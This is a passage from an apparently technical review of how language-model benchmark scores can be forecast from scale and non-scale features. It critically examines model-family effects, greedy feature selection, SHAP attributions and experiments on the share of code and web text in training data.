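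Even with the right labels, the trees may have an advantage unrelated to shape, because they can use D to help identify a model's family. Developers often train every size in a family on the same number of tokens, as EleutherAI did with Pythia. A few splits on D can then separate the Pythia models from another developer's, and the trees can give each group its own typical score. The log-linear fit can't do this, because its forecast can only move steadily in one direction as D increases.

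Token counts have grown over the years as data and model design have improved, so D may also be a proxy for a model's age. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such time effects are likely in their data. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement in predicting GSM8K scores comes from fitting a nonlinear curve and how much from distinguishing between model families.

### One family or many

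Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied how families differ, using 77 base models from 21 families. They combined scores on eight benchmarks into a few summary measures, the first of which captured nearly 80% of the variation between models. Within a family, this measure, S, rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, C:

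$$S \approx \theta_f \log C + \nu_f$$

The subscript f means each family has its own slope, θ, and starting level, ν. The fits had an R-squared above 0.9. The levels and slopes varied because some families turn compute into capability more efficiently than others.

Suppose, as an invented example, that models in one family score 30, 40 and 50 at 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations, and models in another score 45, 55 and 65. Each family follows a perfect straight line, but a single line fitted to all six models regardless of family gives 37.5, 47.5 and 57.5. It misses every model by 7.5 points and has an R-squared of only 0.54. A mediocre fit across families, like the 0.55 on LAMBADA, can therefore occur even when scaling within each family is very regular.

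The high R-squared values within families are less impressive than they look, partly because fits within a family often rest on only three to five models, as Ruan and colleagues note. If three models score 10, 20 and 40 at equal steps of log compute, a straight line has an R-squared of 0.96. That line would forecast 53 for the next step, whereas continued doubling would give 80. Ruan and colleagues also use a summary measure that averages over benchmarks, and an average is easier to fit than a single score.

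Forecasts can go wrong within a single model family. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) fitted formulas to the five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to forecast the LAMBADA loss of the three with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. Its percentage errors are for loss, not accuracy, so they aren't comparable with the 9.5 points in the table above. For example, if the true loss is 1.50, an error of 5.89% is about 0.09, which gives a forecast perplexity of 4.9 or 4.1 instead of the actual 4.5.

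They tried formulas with different numbers of fitted coefficients, both on the standard Pythia models and on those trained on deduplicated text:

| Formula for loss | Error on the small standard models | Error on the large standard models | Error on the large deduplicated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law in N, two coefficients | 4.7% | 21.98% | 22.13% |
| Power law plus a constant, three coefficients | 2.7% | 5.89% | 10.22% |
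| Extended version, five coefficients | 2.1% | 33.4% | 23.3% |

The constant corresponds to E in the Chinchilla formula, and without it the forecast for the largest model was 0.50 too low. The five-coefficient version fits the small models best but gives the worst forecasts. With only five model sizes to fit, very different combinations of coefficients describe the small models almost equally well but give different forecasts for the large ones.

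Even the best formula's error was nearly twice as large for the deduplicated models as for the standard ones, although both have the same sizes and design. Using only one family avoids differences in recipe but leaves very few models to fit.

### Giving each family its own starting level

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, looked for a compromise between one law for everybody and a separate law for each family. They assume that benchmark scores reflect a few underlying skills, and that each skill depends on scale as follows:

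$$\text{skill} = \alpha_f + \beta_1\log N + \beta_2\log D + \beta_3\log N\log D$$

All families share the three β coefficients, so models from every family help to estimate how skill grows with scale. Only α, the starting level, differs between families. One small model is enough to estimate a family's α, and the formula can then forecast the family's larger models. In the invented example above, a single score from the second family would show that it sits 15 points above the first, and the forecasts for its other models would be exact.

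Maia Polo and colleagues tested this on twelve benchmarks with data from 30 families. For each test family, they used only the smallest model and forecast the others. The simplest method they compared theirs with was an S-shaped function of compute that Owen proposed in 2024, with the same coefficients for every family. Their method often had lower errors than the alternatives, but on some benchmarks, a version with one starting level for all families forecast about as well as the version with a separate level for each.

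This probably depends on the skill. The skill behind ARC Challenge, HellaSwag and Winogrande depended strongly on both parameter count and token count, and seemed to depend less on the family. That fits the results of Liu and colleagues, whose log-linear forecasts for these three benchmarks were off by only 4 to 5 points without any family information. The skill behind GSM8K and MMLU depended mainly on model size and little on the number of tokens.

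The more elaborate parts of the method may improve forecasts less than each family's starting level does. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), a law that used only compute and a starting level for each family made slightly better forecasts than the paper's own model of hidden skills, which was about as accurate as Sloth.

A family's starting level is useful for forecasting, but it doesn't explain why families differ, because it combines the effects of data quality, design and everything else the family's models have in common. A forecaster also can't estimate it for a family with no finished models. Liu and colleagues try to replace it with non-scale features that a developer knows before training.

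### Scale and false beliefs

Model size also loosely predicts accuracy on a test of reasoning about what other people believe. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open models from five families, including base and instruction-tuned models, in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. In one story, David leaves some wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is away. The text stops just before saying where David thinks the wine is, and the model is right if it gives "garage" a higher probability than "fridge". In other versions, David sees Marta move the wine, so "fridge" is right.

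The models averaged 56.4% over 192 such passages, where guessing gives 50%. The best model scored 74.5%, and people scored about 82.7%. Trott and colleagues then fitted a linear formula to predict accuracy from log N, log D and whether the model had instruction tuning. Its R-squared was 0.44. Only N had a statistically significant effect, and a tenfold increase in parameters added about 8 points.

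The result for D is weak evidence that training data don't matter. If token counts differ mostly between families, it is hard to separate the effect of more tokens from other differences between developers' models using 41 models from five families. The comparison between base and instruction-tuned models also depends on the prompt. The tuned models averaged 59.4% when completing the story and 62% when answering a question in their usual chat format.

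Larger models did not always score higher. The best results came from OLMo 2 models with 13 billion parameters, which were less than half the size of the largest models in the main test. In a separate run, Trott and colleagues tested seven larger models, including versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, and none scored above 73.4%. When they compared the models' responses passage by passage, the models clustered strongly by family.

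## How much the added features reduce the error, by task and shot setting

Liu and colleagues compared a scale-only predictor, which uses the numbers of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), with an all-features predictor, which adds non-scale features. Both are boosted trees tested with the same cross-validation, so the difference between their errors should reflect the added information. The choice and number of added features varied by benchmark.

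### Greedy feature selection

The database describes each model with 17 non-scale facts about its architecture and training data, such as the number of attention heads or the share of code. It also has 32 measures of the text the model generates, many recorded as both an average and a standard deviation.

Giving the trees everything at once would be risky. Each training set has only about 61 models, and with so many features some will match the scores by coincidence. Testing every combination is also out of the question, because even 49 features can be combined in more than 500 trillion ways. Liu and colleagues used greedy selection instead, which considers one feature at a time:

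1. Fit the trees with only N and D, and measure the mean absolute error (MAE).
2. Add one of the remaining features, refit the trees and measure the error again. Do this separately for every remaining feature.
3. Keep the feature that lowers the error most.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the best remaining feature lowers the error by less than 0.0001.

With 49 candidates, choosing two features this way takes 97 trials, compared with 1,176 for testing every pair.

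Greedy selection can miss features that help only in combination. Suppose the error with N and D is 6.0 points, and feature A lowers it to 5.5. Features B and C do nothing separately but would lower it to 4.5 as a pair. Greedy selection picks A first, and if neither B nor C helps when added alone to A, it stops at 5.5 without testing the pair. It can also leave out a useful feature because it has already selected a very similar one, so a feature's absence from the final list doesn't mean it is irrelevant.

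The stopping threshold of 0.0001 is very low. If scores run from 0 to 1, it is a hundredth of a percentage point, while the 95% confidence interval for the final error on Winogrande is 0.07 points either way. A feature can easily meet the threshold by chance. And because the procedure only accepts features that lower the error, some improvement is almost guaranteed on the data used for selection. The size of the improvement is therefore more informative than the fact that the features help on every benchmark.

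The number of added features ranges from one on XNLI (the share of web text in the training data) to seven on Winogrande. LAMBADA has the largest gain with only two features (the share of code in the training data and whether the model runs parts of each layer in parallel), so more features don't necessarily mean a larger gain.

The selection of features also seems unstable. One version of the paper's appendix lists GSM8K twice, with two different sets of features. The first set includes the shares of reference works and books in the training data, and how much an educational-quality score varies across the model's generated texts. The second includes the share of academic text, the length of the training sequences, the ratio between two layer widths, and how often the model generates phrases such as "Question:". The two sets have only N and D in common. Another version of the appendix lists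 only the first set. With so few models and so many related features, a small change in the procedure could plausibly produce a completely different list.

### The gain on each benchmark

The table gives the errors for eight of the thirteen forecasts, ordered by relative reduction. Errors on LogiQA2 and MathQA are in Brier score points multiplied by 100, and the rest are in percentage points. The last column is the added features' share of the total improvement over guessing the median score.

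| Benchmark | Solved examples | Error, N and D only | Error, with added features | Gain | Relative reduction | Share of whole improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 0 | 9.51 | 6.85 | 2.66 | 28% | 26% |
| GSM8K | 5 | 6.04 | 5.10 | 0.94 | 16% | 9% |
| HumanEval | 0 | 8.08 | 6.93 | 1.15 | 14% | 24% |
| MMLU | 0 | 4.76 | 4.10 | 0.66 | 14% | 8% |
| MMLU | 5 | 3.97 | 3.54 | 0.43 | 11% | 5% |
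| Winogrande | 5 | 3.39 | 3.09 | 0.30 | 9% | 4% |
| LogiQA2 | 0 | 4.74 | 4.60 | 0.14 | 3% | 2% |
| MathQA | 0 | 2.83 | 2.75 | 0.08 | 3% | 2% |

The added features mostly help where scale alone predicts poorly. LAMBADA and HumanEval have the largest errors with N and D only, and their errors fall by the most points when the features are added. LogiQA2 is the main exception. Its scale-only error is almost the same as 0-shot MMLU's, but the features reduce it by only about a fifth as much.

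LAMBADA and HumanEval also still have the largest errors after the features are added. On HumanEval, the features reduce the error by 1.15 points, or about two of the 164 problems, which leaves an error of about eleven problems. A developer choosing between two code models a few points apart would get little help from either predictor.

These averages can hide large differences between models. An average gain of 2.66 points over 92 models is a total reduction in error of about 245 points. If, hypothetically, 20 models with unusual training data accounted for all of it, their forecasts would improve by about 12 points each and the other 72 would not change. So despite the 28% overall reduction, the features might not improve the forecast for an ordinary model at all, and might improve it for an unusual one by far more than the average.

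Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the small gains on tasks with Brier scores. The Brier score may respond less to sudden improvements in ability, or these tasks may leave less room for better forecasts. Comparing GSM8K with MathQA can't show which explanation is right. Both test mathematics, and the error falls by 16% on GSM8K and 3% on MathQA, but GSM8K requires the model to write out an answer while MathQA is multiple-choice. Separating the effect of the metric from that of the task would require scoring the same answers with both metrics.

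It is also unclear whether the gains are small on all four Brier benchmarks. The paper's text gives a range of about 3% to 6%, which matches one version of the results, where the error falls from 6.68 to 6.30 on XNLI (6%) and from 6.74 to 6.53 on ANLI (3%). Another version has a 16% reduction on XNLI, but the text still gives the old range. Most likely, Liu and colleagues revised the figures and forgot to update the sentence. If the 16% is correct, the reduction on XNLI would be level with that on GSM8K, which would weaken the case for a general difference between Brier scores and accuracy.

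The headline range is the same either way. Liu and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings gives a relative improvement of 3% to 28%, and those limits come from MathQA and LAMBADA.

### The share of the whole improvement

The relative reduction depends only on the last step, from N and D to the full set of features. It doesn't show how much N and D had already achieved. The share in the last column of the table does:

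$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{error with N and D} - \text{error with added features}}{\text{error of the median} - \text{error with added features}}$$

Guessing the median score on LAMBADA gives an error of 16.89 points. The trees lower it to 9.51 with N and D, and to 6.85 with the added features as well. The added features account for 2.66 points, or 26%, of the total improvement of 10.04 points.

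The added features reduce the error by similar percentages on GSM8K (16%) and HumanEval (14%), but they account for 9% of the total reduction from the median's error on GSM8K and 24% on HumanEval. On GSM8K, N and D already remove most of the median's error, so the features refine a forecast that is fairly good. N and D remove much less of the error on HumanEval, so the features account for more of what can be predicted about coding scores.

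By this measure, LAMBADA no longer ranks first. The share is about 32% on TruthfulQA and about 28% on the version of XNLI with the larger gain. The Kaplan formula also fits these two benchmarks worst. The absolute improvement on TruthfulQA is still small, because the features lower the error by just under half a point.

The share also depends on adding N and D before the other features. Suppose guessing the median has an error of 10 points, N and D alone lower it to 6, the other features alone lower it to 7, and everything together lowers it to 5. If N and D are added first, the other features account for 1 point of the 5-point reduction, or 20%. If the other features are added first, they account for 3 points, or 60%. The order matters in this way whenever the two kinds of information overlap, and they probably do here, since newer models tend to have both more training tokens and a more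 modern design. So 26% is the share that the features add for someone who already knows N and D. It is weak evidence of how much data and architecture matter to a LAMBADA score.

A demanding test would measure the gains from the added features against the best forecast that N and D alone can give, whichever function produces it. The trees do better than the log-linear fit for all eight forecasts in the table, so this test would leave the gains unchanged.

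On ANLI, by contrast, the log-linear fit does slightly better than the trees. Measuring from it reduces the features' gain by 0.23 points, leaving very little. With the other version's all-features error of 6.53, the features would do worse than the log-linear fit without them. Choosing the better fit after seeing the errors slightly favours the scale-only side, but the gain on ANLI was small even when measured from the trees.

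### The results with LightGBM

If the features helped about as much in the LightGBM version of the comparison, that would be good evidence that the gains don't depend on one program's quirks.

Unfortunately, except on XNLI and ANLI, the errors listed there for N and D alone are probably log-linear errors with the wrong label. This table gives the errors as published for all thirteen forecasts, with the reduction that they imply:

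| Benchmark | Solved examples | Error labelled as N and D only | Error, with added features | Implied reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5 | 8.39 | 3.05 | 64% |
| MMLU | 0 | 9.12 | 4.21 | 54% |
| GSM8K | 5 | 11.03 | 5.78 | 48% |
| LAMBADA | 0 | 9.60 | 6.39 | 33% |
| HellaSwag | 10 | 4.29 | 3.14 | 27% |
| ARC Challenge | 25 | 4.91 | 3.61 | 26% |
| MathQA | 0 | 3.89 | 2.95 | 24% |
| TruthfulQA | 0 | 3.40 | 2.61 | 23% |
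| Winogrande | 5 | 3.99 | 3.09 | 23% |
| HumanEval | 0 | 8.61 | 6.80 | 21% |
| XNLI | 0 | 4.70 | 4.32 | 8% |
| LogiQA2 | 0 | 8.77 | 8.29 | 5% |
| ANLI | 0 | 6.14 | 6.05 | 1% |

A reduction of 64% on 5-shot MMLU would be nearly six times the 11% that Liu and colleagues found with XGBoost. If the first column holds log-linear errors, most of that 64% comes from replacing the log-linear model with a tree-based one. The table then can't be used to replicate the gain from the added features, because it has no LightGBM forecast without them.

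The all-features column is still useful as a check on the other program. On seven of the eight forecasts in the earlier table, the two programs' errors with all features differ by an average of 0.3 points, which is small but not negligible next to the gains from adding features. On 5-shot MMLU, the programs differ by 0.49 points, while adding the features reduced XGBoost's error by 0.43 points.

LogiQA2 is the eighth, and the two programs give very different errors on it. With all features, LightGBM has an error of 8.29, compared with 4.60 for XGBoost. XGBoost's error is 4.74 with only N and D. The methods are similar, so the gap between them is hard to explain, and it casts some doubt on the LogiQA2 figures in one table or the other.

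Comparing LightGBM's errors with all features to XGBoost's errors with N and D alone gives a rough substitute for the missing comparison. The error falls by 33% on LAMBADA, 20% on HellaSwag, 16% on HumanEval and only 4% on GSM8K, and it rises slightly on MathQA. Part of each difference comes from the change of program, and the LightGBM figures come from a single run. Even so, the gains on LAMBADA and HumanEval seem fairly reliable, while the 16% reduction on GSM8K may be partly due to the choice of program.

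### Shot settings

The features might help more when the prompt has no solved examples, because a short prompt can leave the task unclear. Whether a base model can still do the task may depend on the kind of text it was trained on. The share of code or academic text gives direct information about that, which N and D do not. Five examples would make the task clearer for every model, so training data might then matter less.

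MMLU is the only benchmark that Liu and colleagues ran at two settings, and its results fit this idea. The questions are the same at both settings, and the scores vary about equally, since guessing the median gives an error of 11.98 points at 0-shot and 12.25 at 5-shot. With only N and D, the error is 4.76 at 0-shot and 3.97 at 5-shot. Adding the other features lowers these errors by 14% and 11%.

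Adding five solved examples to the prompt therefore reduced the error of forecasts from scale slightly more than adding the features did. The 5-shot error with only N and D is lower than the 0-shot error with all the features included, which is 4.10. A forecaster who can choose the test could gain more by adding examples to the prompt than by collecting facts about architecture and data.

It is much less certain that the features help more at 0-shot. The reductions, 14% and 11%, differ little, and the difference comes from a single benchmark. The features do narrow the gap in error between the two settings from 0.79 points to 0.56, as they would if they captured part of what makes 0-shot scores harder to predict. But LightGBM's errors with all features are 4.21 and 3.05, a gap of 1.16.

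At 0-shot, greedy selection added the type of layer normalisation, the activation function and the share of code in the training data. At 5-shot, it added six features, none of which are on the 0-shot list. Unstable selection seems the more likely explanation for this difference, given the two unrelated lists for GSM8K, though different properties of a model may matter when the prompt has examples.

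Pooling the benchmarks doesn't solve the problem, because each of the others has only one shot setting. The Open LLM Leaderboard fixed most of these settings in advance. ARC Challenge is the only 25-shot test and HellaSwag the only 10-shot one, so any effect of using 25 examples can't be separated from the effect of asking science questions. The 0-shot group contains word prediction, coding and logic problems, as well as most or all of the Brier benchmarks. A difference between the groups could come from any of these factors.

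The averages also change with small decisions about which tests to include. Among the eight forecasts in the first table, the mean relative reduction in error is 12.4% for the five 0-shot tests and 11.7% for the three 5-shot tests, which suggests that the shot setting has no effect. Without LAMBADA, the 0-shot mean falls to 8.5%, and the features seem to help more at 5-shot.

The comparison between shot settings also depends on how MathQA is labeled. Liu and colleagues mark it as 0-shot in both tables of errors but as 5-shot in their list of selected features. Counting it as 5-shot, and including LAMBADA again, makes the mean reduction in error 14.8% for 0-shot tasks and 9.5% for 5-shot tasks. The features would then seem to help much more at 0-shot, although no forecast has changed.

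Other research shows that test settings can affect how predictable scores are. Lourie and colleagues found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment can completely change how scores scale, but the experiments they compared differed in much more than the number of solved examples, so their results don't isolate its effect.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws* (2025) studies k, the number of attempts a model gets at each problem. Changing k changes the fitted scaling law, and forecasts from compute are slightly less accurate when k is small. HumanEval's pass@1 uses a k of 1, the smallest possible value, which might slightly increase the error on that task. These results don't apply to the shot setting, which is the number of solved examples a model reads before its first attempt.

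A proper test would run the same models on the same questions with 0, 1, 5 and 25 examples, and fit both predictors separately to each set of scores. It would also need to use the same list of features at every setting, because changing the list could produce a difference unrelated to the number of examples.

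## What data composition adds

All thirteen of the all-features forecasts that Liu and colleagues made use at least one fact about the mix of training data. They took these facts from papers and model pages, which usually describe a corpus only in broad categories, and recorded six percentages per model:

| Share of training data | What it covers | Forecasts that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Programs and text about programming | ARC Challenge, HellaSwag, 0-shot MMLU, Winogrande, ANLI, LAMBADA, HumanEval |
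| Books | Fiction and narrative non-fiction | GSM8K, Winogrande, ANLI, MathQA |
| Web | News, blogs, forums, shops and other sites | ANLI, LogiQA2, XNLI |
| Reference | Encyclopedias, textbooks, court documents, instruction data | GSM8K, HellaSwag |
| Academic | Research papers and patents | HellaSwag, 5-shot MMLU |
| English | Any text in English | TruthfulQA, HumanEval |

The share of code in the training data appears in seven forecasts, more than any other non-scale feature. The exact assignment of features to forecasts is less reliable, because the greedy selection that produced it is unstable.

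XNLI is the only benchmark on which the whole gain comes from data composition, because the web share is the only feature added there. Liu and colleagues don't report how much of the gain each feature brings on the other benchmarks.

Developers often don't publish their full data mix, so these percentages are incomplete for many models. When a value is missing, XGBoost sends the language model down whichever branch of the tree gave the lower error during fitting. A missing value can therefore also improve a forecast, because it is a clue to who made the model.

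### How SHAP values divide up a forecast

Liu and colleagues used SHAP values to see how each feature moves the forecasts. SHAP values build on a 1953 method by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members. Here the members are the features, and the winnings are the difference between one model's forecast and the average forecast for all models.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the trees forecast a HumanEval score of 38% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 30% code in its training data:

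| What the forecaster knows | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Nothing about this model | 20% |
| Only its size | 24% |
| Only its code share | 28% |
| Both | 38% |

If size is added to the forecast first, it contributes 4 points and the code share then contributes 14. In the other order, the code share contributes 8 points and size contributes 10. Each feature's SHAP value is its average contribution over the two orders, which is 7 points for size and 11 for the code share. The two values sum to the 18-point difference from the average forecast.

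With more features, the calculation averages over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

F is the full set of features, S is a set of features the forecaster already knows, and v(S) is the forecast from S alone. The bracketed term is the change in the forecast when feature i is added to S, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The HumanEval forecast uses six features, including N and D, which can be added in 720 orders.

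A SHAP value describes how the fitted trees make predictions, so an 11-point value for code doesn't mean that adding code to the training data would raise a model's score by 11 points. Many of the models in this collection that were trained on a lot of code come from a few projects, such as Salesforce's CodeGen family. The SHAP value for code can therefore include the effects of other things those models have in common.

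### Code against language

N and D have a large influence on every forecast. Among the other features, Liu and colleagues found the clearest pattern for code. As the share of code rises, predicted scores rise on HumanEval and fall on LAMBADA, HellaSwag, ARC Challenge and Winogrande. The trees predict a gain on HumanEval and a penalty on the language tasks above roughly 20% to 25% code, so Liu and colleagues suggest 15% to 25% as a compromise. For language tasks alone, they put the best share at about 8%.

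When comparing its results with earlier work, the paper calls 15% to 25% the optimal ratio for natural language reasoning, which conflicts with the 8%. The range makes more sense as a compromise, since the paper's own plots show the language penalty starting inside it.

For a given number of training tokens, more code means less of other kinds of text. LAMBADA scores could fall because the added code does some harm, or because the model was trained on fewer stories.

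### The confirmatory runs

Liu and colleagues also trained their own models to check the findings on code and web text. Each model had 460 million parameters and the architecture of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They trained the models on different mixes of text from Dolma, an open corpus. They stopped each run at 10 billion tokens but had set the learning rate to decline over 100 billion, so these models resemble checkpoints a tenth of the way through a longer run.

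Such small models get few questions right, so Liu and colleagues mostly measured the loss on correct answers, where lower is better. These are the results for the four code mixes:

| Code share | LAMBADA | HumanEval | Winogrande | ARC Challenge | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.406 | 1.533 | 3.944 | 3.620 | 2.300 |
| 20% | 3.419 | 1.350 | 3.989 | 3.685 | 2.293 |
| 25% | 3.426 | 1.331 | 3.966 | 3.651 | 2.295 |
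| 30% | 3.426 | 1.331 | 3.967 | 3.967 | 2.295 |

Raising the share of code from 10% to 25% lowers the HumanEval loss by 0.202, which makes each token of a correct program about 22% more probable on a geometric average. Nine-tenths of that improvement is reached by 20% code. The LAMBADA loss rises by only 0.020, or about a 2% fall in probability, and GSM8K barely changes. Results on Winogrande and ARC Challenge are best at 10% code but worse at 20% than at 25%, so there is no steady trend.

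The directions of the effects fit the predicted trade-off, at least for LAMBADA and HumanEval. But no mix has less than 10% code, so the runs can't test whether the best share for language tasks is the recommended 8%, 3%, or no code at all.

The case for 15% to 25% code is also weak, because the best compromise depends on how much one values each task. The sum of the LAMBADA and HumanEval losses is 4.939 at 10% code, 4.769 at 20% and 4.757 at 25%, so by that measure the mix is still improving at 25%. A developer who cared mainly about language would use much less code.

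The 30% row probably contains an error. It matches the 25% row to three decimals on LAMBADA, HumanEval and GSM8K, and differs by 0.001 on Winogrande. Two models trained on different mixes would almost never agree that closely. Its ARC Challenge value is also far from the other three and identical to the Winogrande value beside it, which looks like a copying mistake. That leaves no reliable run above 25% code, where the penalty on language tasks is supposed to outweigh the benefit. The published training settings list a single random seed, so it is unclear how much the losses would vary between repeated runs of the same mix.

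For web text there were three mixes, with the other sources kept in the same proportions to one another:

| Web share | Margin loss on TruthfulQA | Accuracy on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2363 | 28.86% |
| 50% | 0.2342 | 28.40% |
| 90% | 0.2462 | 28.03% |

The margin loss compares the average log probability per token of the most probable false answer with that of the most probable true one. All three values are positive, so the models tend to favour the false answer, by factors of about 1.27, 1.26 and 1.28 per token. The 50% mix does best, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge as an exception to the predicted trend.

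Accuracy falls as the web share rises, but only by 0.83 points in total, or about seven of the 817 questions. The standard error of a single accuracy near 28% is about 1.6 points. The differences between the three models can be somewhat more precise than that because all three answered the same questions, but variation between training runs makes them less precise. These accuracies are therefore no real evidence that web text makes a model less truthful.

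The runs also test a slightly different claim from the one the trees suggested, because the web feature selected for TruthfulQA was the share of web-like passages in text the models generated. Greedy selection didn't choose the documented web share for this benchmark.

### Experiments that vary only the code

In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on code. They trained six models at the AI company Cohere, each with 470 million parameters, on 200 billion tokens per model, twenty times as many as in the runs above. Code made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of each model's tokens.

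On a group of natural language reasoning tasks, the model trained on 25% code did best, scoring 3.4% higher than the one trained on none (all differences here are relative). Scores held up until 75% code, and the model trained only on code scored 18.3% below the one without any. World knowledge scores, measured with factual questions, were 3.4% lower than with no code at 25% code, 31% lower at 75% and 86% lower at 100%. Coding scores rose linearly with the share of code.

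The trade-off is real, but the proportion of code at which it begins depends on the task. The model with 75% code still performed well on reasoning, which fits poorly with a penalty that begins above 25%. On factual questions, performance is already worse at 25%.

Liu and colleagues overstate what their data show when they say that their range refines the earlier estimate of 25%. Aryabumi and colleagues tested nothing between 0% and 25%, and Liu and colleagues' usable runs cover only 10% to 25%. Together, the results are compatible with a best share for language tasks somewhere below 25%, but the two studies used different tasks and measures, and neither included a model trained with 5% or 8% code.

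The share of code in the training data also doesn't capture the code's order or quality, and both matter a lot. Aryabumi and colleagues trained one model on 400 billion tokens of an even mix of code and text. They trained another on 200 billion tokens of code, then 200 billion tokens of mostly text with 10% code, which made its data 55% code overall. The model that had code first did 17.3% better on world knowledge and the evenly mixed one did 54.5% better on coding, though a forecaster who knew only the shares would have expected similar scores.

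In a separate test with models trained only on code, replacing 10% of the ordinary code with synthetic Python problems that had formally verified solutions raised coding scores by 44.9% and reasoning scores by 9%, without changing the share of code.

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, tried to separate the effect of more code from that of less text. They trained models with 374 million parameters in two settings, using five random seeds for each mix. In the "competitive" setting, the total stayed at 132 billion tokens and code replaced text. In the "additive" setting, every model got 132 billion tokens of text plus up to 132 billion tokens of code. They also trained text-only models on the same total number of tokens as the additive models.

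Code helped with tasks whose output looks like code. In one of these, a fine-tuned model turns sentences such as "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" into logical expressions with labelled parts. On the hardest sentences, the fitted trend rises by about 15 points as the code share goes from 0% to 100%. Arithmetic also improved, but in the competitive setting it peaked at 40% to 50% code and then tended to decline.

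Training on code lowered scores on other tasks, such as rewriting active sentences in the passive or answering general knowledge questions like how many legs a horse has. These scores fell even in the additive setting, where the models lost no text, so missing text can't be the whole explanation. Petty and colleagues suspect that models learn less about natural language when it makes up a smaller proportion of their training data.

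Petty and colleagues also fitted a trend to each of the 204 tasks in BIG-bench except those about code. To see what chance alone would produce, they shuffled the code shares within each task and fitted the trends again. For multiple-choice tasks in the competitive setting, the real trends were more spread out than the shuffled ones (p = 0.0002), and their upper quartile was higher (p = 0.006). The average trend was not significantly different. This result supports the claim that code clearly helps on some tasks and makes scores vary more between tasks. It gives weaker support to the paper's conclusion that code tends to help overall. A forecaster would need to estimate the effect of code separately for each benchmark, as Liu and colleagues do.

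### Different corpora with the same shares

Two corpora made up almost entirely of web pages can produce models of very different quality. The best data for studying this come from *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), which covers 1,050 models trained on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. Every full run used 100 training tokens per parameter.

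At any one size, the models trained on the 25 corpora have the same N and D, so a scale-only predictor would give 25 identical forecasts. Any difference in the actual scores comes from the data or from chance. The six percentages that Liu and colleagues recorded wouldn't help much either. Several of the corpora, including C4, RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline, are differently filtered versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so their web shares would all be close to 100%.

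Magnusson and colleagues tested whether small-scale experiments can predict which corpus is best. The simplest method is to train a small model on each corpus, rank the corpora by score, and assume that the ranking holds for large models. They measured success as the share of all corpus pairs for which the method picked the corpus that did better at 1 billion parameters.

Comparing models of 150 million parameters trained on two different datasets correctly predicted which dataset would be better for a larger model in about 80% of pairs. That is about 60 errors in 300 pairs, compared with 150 from guessing. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size, so each small run uses only about 2% as much compute as a large one.

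Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of scaling laws, most of them two-step forecasts, fitted separately for each corpus. For the same compute, none picked the winning corpus more often than simply ranking the corpora at a single size. This is a little surprising, because a ranking at one size cannot predict that one corpus will overtake another at a larger size. Such crossovers must be fairly uncommon, or the fitted curves must be too noisy to predict them.

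Data composition predicts scores reliably only if the differences between corpora are larger than the random variation between runs. Suppose two corpora differ by 1 point on average, and a developer trains one model on each. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the model trained on the better corpus scores higher about 92% of the time. With a standard deviation of 2 points, it scores higher only 64% of the time. Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations as high as 2 points for some corpora, even among models with 1 billion parameters. This variation also limits how accurately anyone can forecast a single model's score from its training data.

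How well small models can rank training corpora depends heavily on the benchmark. They do well on MMLU, where scores have little random variation, and on ARC-Easy, where scores differ widely between corpora. Ranking corpora well on HellaSwag takes much more compute. On BoolQ, rankings were hardly better than guessing until the models used nearly as much compute as the target model.

Scoring the small models by the probability they give to correct answers, instead of by accuracy, helps on some tasks. It made HumanEval rankings about 80% correct, whereas accuracy had been almost useless because the small models solved so few problems. It did not help on the two mathematics benchmarks tested. Patel and colleagues later ranked the same 25 corpora by measuring how well models predict expert-written solutions. Their rankings were as accurate as those from ordinary benchmark scores and took roughly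 10,000 times less compute.

A developer can probably predict benchmark scores much better from a small training run on the corpus than from the percentages of web text and code in it. Outsiders usually can't do such a run because they don't have the corpus.

### Data effects that loss doesn't capture

A developer who already knows a model's loss might not need to know anything about its data, if better data raised scores only by lowering the loss. The finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that the training corpus changes the relation between losses counts against this. For models trained on one corpus, loss on general text and loss on the correct benchmark answers follow a curve:

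$$L_{\text{task}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{task}}$$

The two E terms are the lowest losses that models trained on this corpus could reach on the general text and on the task. K and κ set the shape of the curve. As a model trains, it moves along the curve and both losses fall.

Models trained on different corpora fall on different curves, so two models can predict general text equally well and still differ on the benchmark answers. Even removing duplicate documents from the Pile, a widely used corpus, shifted the curve slightly, which supports Liu and colleagues' decision to count models trained on the original and deduplicated versions as distinct.

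Changing the tokenizer had little effect in most cases. But one set of models from another group deviated from the expected curve, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect this is because those models used the same parameters for reading tokens and for predicting them.

Data features would therefore probably still improve a forecast that already uses loss on a standard text. The study doesn't show by how much, because it measured loss on answers rather than accuracy.

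### Training on the test task

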